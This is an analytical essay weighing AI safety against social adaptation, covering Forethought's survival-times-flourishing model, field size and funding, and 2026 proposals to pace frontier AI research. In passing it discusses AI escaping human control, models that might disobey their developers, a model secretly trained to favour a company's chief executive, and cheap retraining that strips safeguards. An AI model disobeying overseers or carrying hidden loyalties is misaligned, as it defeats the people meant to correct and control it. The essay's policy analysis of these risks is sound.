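Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) presents a simple model of scale, which MacAskill developed with the economist Philip Trammell. In this model, the expected value of the long-run future is S × F. S (Surviving) is the chance of getting through this century without a near-total loss of the future's value. F (Flourishing) is the average value of the future if people avoid such a loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

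In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. The future's expected value is then 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 0.1. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × F to the total, while raising F by one point adds 0.01 × S. A point of S is therefore worth F/S points of F, which is only 0.125 on MacAskill's numbers. But if people have a 50% chance of surviving and would then do rather well (S = 0.5 and F = 0.8), a point of S is worth 1.6 points of F, so it is better to improve survival.

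| S | F | One point of S is worth | Gain from raising S to 1 | Gain from raising F to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 points of F | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 points of F | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.77 points of F | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 points of F | 0.051 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 points of F | 0.4 | 0.1 |

On MacAskill's numbers, completely solving the problem of Flourishing would do 36 times as much good as completely solving the problem of Surviving. Forethought thinks the ratio could reasonably be anywhere from 1.9 to 9,801, and leans towards about 100. These ratios are all above 1 because the examples all have S at 0.65 or more and F at 0.5 or less. The last row of the table is outside those limits, and its ratio is 0.25.

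The fourth row uses an earlier example's figures: a 6% chance that safety fails, and an average loss of 15% of the value from social failures if safety succeeds. Flourishing still has more room for improvement in this row, but the ratio is under 3. Most of the disagreement is therefore about F. People who think a free, happy and fair society would be nearly as good as a future can get will give F a much higher value than people who think such a society would waste most of what was possible.

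### Why the model can't settle the question

F doesn't measure how comfortable or well adjusted people are, so the figure of 36 doesn't show that social adjustment is the hardest problem. If everyone in a civilisation had a good income and a satisfying hobby, but the civilisation mistreated a trillion digital minds, F could be close to zero.

The model also leaves out nearly everything that happens before 2100. MacAskill and Trammell exclude near-term value because they assume that almost all expected value lies in the long-run future. A 25-year epidemic of depression among people who had lost their jobs would hardly affect F if their grandchildren were fine, so anyone who cares about those 25 years needs to count them separately.

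Survival also has an unusual meaning in the model. Forethought points out that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, one of them might eventually build a civilisation, so there would still be a significant chance of "survival".

A more practical difficulty is that S and F don't correspond to safety and adaptation. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure of Surviving, so a law that keeps people in control of the state could raise S even though it is a form of adaptation. However, he also lists reducing the concentration of power among humans as a way to improve Flourishing. Suppose such a law would stop a dictator from using obedient AI to take over the world permanently. If his world would be 5% as good as the best feasible future, humanity would survive and the law would prevent a loss in F. If it would be only 0.05% as good, the law would prevent an existential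 catastrophe, because Forethought treats a future as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

S and F may also rise and fall together. Forethought gives the example of a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and F is 19%. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and F is 1%. Someone who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world. Expected F is then 1.9% rather than the overall average of 10%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what that average would suggest.

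This example is a better argument for fixing whatever makes the world badly run than for Flourishing, which Forethought uses it to support. The badly run world has an expected value of 0.62 × 0.01, or 0.0062, and removing all risk of catastrophe there would add only 0.0038. Turning it into the well-run world would add 0.18, nearly fifty times as much. The numbers are invented, and people may not know how to make such a change. But if incompetent governments and reckless competition cause both kinds of failure, work to fix them is partly safety and partly adaptation.

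### Who is already working on what

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people worked on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on subjects such as policy and advocacy. The estimates cover staff at organisations that work on safety, and several commenters think they miss many others, including university researchers who don't call their work AI safety.

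The people preparing society for safe AI are harder to count. The same list shows eight full-time staff at Forethought, but some of the governance researchers on it probably work on post-alignment problems too, and a pensions economist could do very useful work without mentioning AI.

Charitable money for AI safety is growing quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in 2025 went to AI. Adding up funders' totals wouldn't show how much the world spends on AI safety, because they may include other causes and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

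Governments spend trillions of dollars a year on pensions, benefits, health care and schools. Whether adaptation is neglected depends partly on whether all of that counts as adaptation. Most of the money keeps existing institutions running, and much of it comes from taxes on work that AI might replace. A government can have a huge pensions budget without paying anyone to work out how to keep paying pensions if wages shrank to a tenth of national income.

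Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. One reason is that people will pay a great deal to avoid dying. The American government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. But hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people a million years from now make good use of other galaxies.

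This argument is convincing about galaxies but much less so about income, because people who lose their jobs will demand help and politicians who want to be re-elected will pay attention. Parts of adaptation are most likely to stay neglected when the victims can't vote, as with the treatment of digital minds or the poverty of call-centre workers in another country, or when the problems don't look urgent until it is too late. Forethought gives the example of AI-enabled military coups. Many people worry about autocracy, but very few work on preventing these coups.

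Neglectedness matters because extra effort usually achieves less as a field gets bigger. Suppose each doubling of the people working on a problem solves the same share of it. Adding ten researchers to a field of ten doubles it, while adding ten to a field of 1,000 is only about a seventieth of a doubling. The donor should then prefer the small field unless a doubling solves at least 70 times as much in the large one. She shouldn't assume the small field will stay that small, though, because one year of high unemployment could bring in thousands of people.

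### Whether more effort would help

Forethought concedes that "if the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails" on tractability. MacAskill calls this concern the strongest argument against his view, so he doesn't claim that Flourishing should have higher priority than Surviving.

People can often reduce threats to survival without persuading everyone else. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a company can pay for alignment research. But giving legal rights to digital minds or dividing up the solar system requires laws and often treaties, which some people will oppose out of self-interest.

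Forethought is more hopeful because AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago, when there were almost no jobs in it and few projects worth funding. Since then, early researchers have worked out which approaches were promising, machine learning has given them something to experiment on, and new organisations have hired people. Researchers also learned to prepare for superintelligence by studying smaller versions of the problem in the models they had. Forethought thinks people could do the same with Flourishing. For example, countries will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and those rules might set precedents for the rest of space.

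The comparison is encouraging, but AI safety researchers can often test an idea on a model within weeks, while it might take decades to learn whether a rule about asteroid mining set a good precedent. It's also too early to call AI safety a success, since a field can gain jobs, funding and conferences without solving its problem.

Forethought concludes that Surviving and Flourishing are at least roughly comparable in priority, and that people should work on both. Its estimates might suggest favoring Flourishing by a wide margin. Its preferred estimate is that Flourishing is about 100 times greater in scale, and it estimates that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels out its greater neglectedness.

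This caution is wise. With the figures least favourable to Flourishing from each of Forethought's ranges, the next unit of effort on it does 1.9 × 10 ÷ 100, or about 0.2 times, as much good as the next unit on Surviving. With the most favourable figures, it does 9,801 × 100 ÷ 10, or about 98,000 times, as much. Because the calculation allows both answers, the donor can't use it to decide how to split $10 million. It is more useful for showing which guesses matter, and for comparing particular projects she knows more about.

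### Which should come first

Adaptation helps only if safety succeeds, as people who want to put safety first often point out. But this reduces the value of adaptation work less than it might seem. If safety has a 20% chance of failing, adaptation work loses 20% of its expected value, and the chance of failure would have to be 90% to cut that value tenfold. Safety work is also less valuable if people will waste the future it protects, which is why the model multiplies S and F.

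It makes sense to work first on problems that are both urgent and hard to reverse, whether they concern safety or adaptation. Some safety failures would be permanent, which is an argument for putting safety first, but some failures of adaptation, such as a lasting loss of democratic control, would be permanent too. The most pressing problems therefore include both preventing AI from escaping human control and deciding who commands automated forces. Teaching people to enjoy more leisure can wait somewhat longer.

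The case for starting on adaptation now is that institutions move much more slowly than AI. Amodei compares politicians facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He says that in four years AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Social reform is slow, which is a reason to start early but also makes early work more likely to fail. If AI takes over most work in three years, a reform that needs eight will arrive too late. If AI takes ten years, the reform will arrive in time if people begin now, but not if they wait until year five. Forethought accepts that work on Flourishing looks better if AI that can do everything people can is at least three years away. Since nobody knows how long there is, it makes sense to fund some reforms that could pass quickly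 and some that need longer.

Experience with current AI gives some support for shifting effort towards adaptation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is far more worried about superintelligence than Amodei is, yet he thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, leaving the economic and social effects. So a ministry planning for the next two years might sensibly spend most of its effort on jobs and schools, while a laboratory building much more powerful models should spend heavily on alignment.

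The two kinds of work also need people with different skills. Safety needs experts on the insides of neural networks, adaptation needs tax lawyers, and someone good at one of these jobs would probably be poor at the other. Forethought expects personal fit to decide many people's careers. The tradeoff between safety and adaptation is more direct for donors, whose money can go to either, and for politicians, who can pass only a limited number of laws each year.

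### When alignment makes misuse easier

Work on safety can make other problems worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a misaligned AI more capable than people might take control from humanity, but that an aligned one could give its owner more power than any earlier technology. If alignment research succeeds, a would-be dictator could use AI to carry out a long plan, which he can't do with an AI that ignores him.

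Some of the main alignment techniques can also make AI more useful to people who want to misuse it. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make it helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest model is also more useful to someone planning a poisoning. Training it to be harmless works against this, but anyone who can retrain the model may be able to undo that training cheaply. With another technique, called representation engineering, researchers change a model's internal activity to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power, but the same technique can make it less honest. Many safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it after building it. Someone who seizes control of a corrigible AI can use this to make it serve him.

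Developers could instead build an AI that resists misuse, even by its own designers. This would stop a dictator from misusing it, but it would also stop well-meaning designers from fixing the AI if its values turned out to be wrong. Aligning it with everyone's interests would remove the conflict in theory, but whoever controls the model might retrain it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques. They don't recommend leaving AI misaligned, and some alignment work may carry little risk of misuse. They think robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, is less likely to help a malicious user.

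Improving alignment can conflict with preventing misuse, and both are part of safety. The conflict also affects adaptation because the most dangerous misuser might be the AI's lawful owner. A donor who funds better alignment at a company accountable to nobody may protect its directors from their AI but leave everyone else less protected from the directors. The more powerful the AI, the more important it is to pair her grant with work on who controls it.

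Releasing a model for anyone to download creates a similar conflict. It helps independent researchers study safety and stops a few companies from keeping all the power, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Either releasing or withholding a model could be right, depending on how dangerous it is.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures are less likely to involve such trade-offs. Outside experts who assess a model before its release can check whether it might disobey people and whether people could use it to make a weapon. Clear liability gives companies a reason to prevent both. Reducing competition between companies or countries makes them less likely to cut corners on safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures like these "uniform improvements" and think there is a substantive reason to give them more weight than narrow technical measures.

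That is good advice for a government that has funded only technical research, but assessors can't do their job unless somebody has invented reliable tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also accept that society could do little to restrain a sufficiently powerful AI that had already escaped human control and was trying to disempower people. Social measures can do more against misuse, which depends on who has access to AI and what stops them from misusing it, and against a gradual loss of control, which depends on many decisions over several years.

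### Slowing AI down

Slowing AI development might help with both safety and adaptation, because both need time. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They worried that this research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

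The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and they didn't all want one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments they added, including one from Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence that they agree on when to use it.

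Some supporters of slowing AI development see it as a way to give society time to prepare. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that society needs enough time to "harden around these new capability levels". Anthropic also said it wanted the ability to slow AI development "so society can prepare".

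*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. Amodei thinks proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He says models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but that current models give researchers plenty to study.

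He proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could help with adaptation as well as safety, because while checking whether a model is likely to disobey its developers, they might discover that a company had secretly trained it to favour the chief executive.

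Amodei also thinks extra time would help the public deliberate about how to use AI, but his old question of what society would do with another year or two applies here too. The EU's slow progress with its rules for high-risk AI suggests that a year might not be enough even for a well-organised parliament. An extra year would help most with reforms that were already drafted. Workers would also have more time to bargain before AI replaced them, but they would have to use it, and a slower rise in unemployment might make everyone feel there was no hurry.

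### How much time a slowdown would buy

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws to control the pace of AI development. One idea is to make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build better ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much difference this would make. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown.

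| Waiting period | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer period rest on the generous assumption that the proposal would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model. Even so, they suggest that the proposal would help a safety team much more than a legislature, because a safety team can run many tests in two months, while a country can't redesign its tax system even in five months.

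A waiting period that slowed AI research wouldn't stop a company from selling a new model to an insurance firm that wanted to replace its clerks. A rule that slowed the replacement of clerks would still let the company build more dangerous models. People who want time for both safety and adaptation may need policies that slow both research and adoption.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

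Dickens wants a pause in AI development partly because of the problems that would remain after alignment is solved. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore these other problems, so a pause might be the only way to get time to work on them. But he accepts that people might waste that time, because most care little about the welfare of wild animals or AI. An aligned superintelligence might even handle such questions better than people given an extra decade. His case for a pause is therefore stronger for problems of income and political power, which people already care about, than for moral errors they don't notice.

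Others would rather wait until AI reaches human level and then pause, so that the AI can help with the research. Dickens (2026) disagrees in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. One reason to think he's right is that companies and governments would be earning far more from AI by then, so they would have more to lose by stopping.

### Objections to slowing down

The most obvious objection is that nobody can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner’s dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. If two companies both delay their next model by a year, neither loses ground to the other, but if only one delays, it may lose its customers and its rival still releases the dangerous model.

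Countries have the same problem. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China has less reason to accept a pause that leaves it permanently behind.

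The players in a prisoner's dilemma can change the incentives. If evaluators could verify that both sides had slowed down, for example, each would have less to fear from cooperating. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though that is much easier to agree to than giving up an advantage.

A slowdown could also backfire. One worry in the debate around *AI pause will likely backfire* is that the least responsible developers would be the most likely to ignore a pause, and so would gain from it. Another is that progress would partly catch up once the pause ended, so people would get powerful AI later but pass through the most dangerous stage faster. A pause that only delayed the danger would do little good unless people used the time to build lasting institutions.

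The other main objection is that delay leads to avoidable deaths and lost wealth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. If AI can eventually replace human labour, it may come to drive nearly all economic growth. Amodei feels the medical harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

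Counting only people now alive, delaying advanced AI by a year is worth it if the delay reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than roughly 0.25 percentage points. This assumes that advanced AI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A year's delay would then mean 20 million more deaths, which is 0.25% of the world's 8 billion people. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the risk is anywhere near the figures he has given, the delay is easily worth it. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should oppose a delay on these grounds.

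The case for delay is weaker for adaptation than for safety, because a year's delay has to prevent social harms as bad as 20 million deaths. It could do so if it kept a country from permanently losing democratic control of its government, but it would be much harder to justify if it only gave accountants another year before they had to retrain. Governments that mainly want to give workers time could let hospitals and drug researchers use new models immediately, while slowing the use of those models to replace staff elsewhere.
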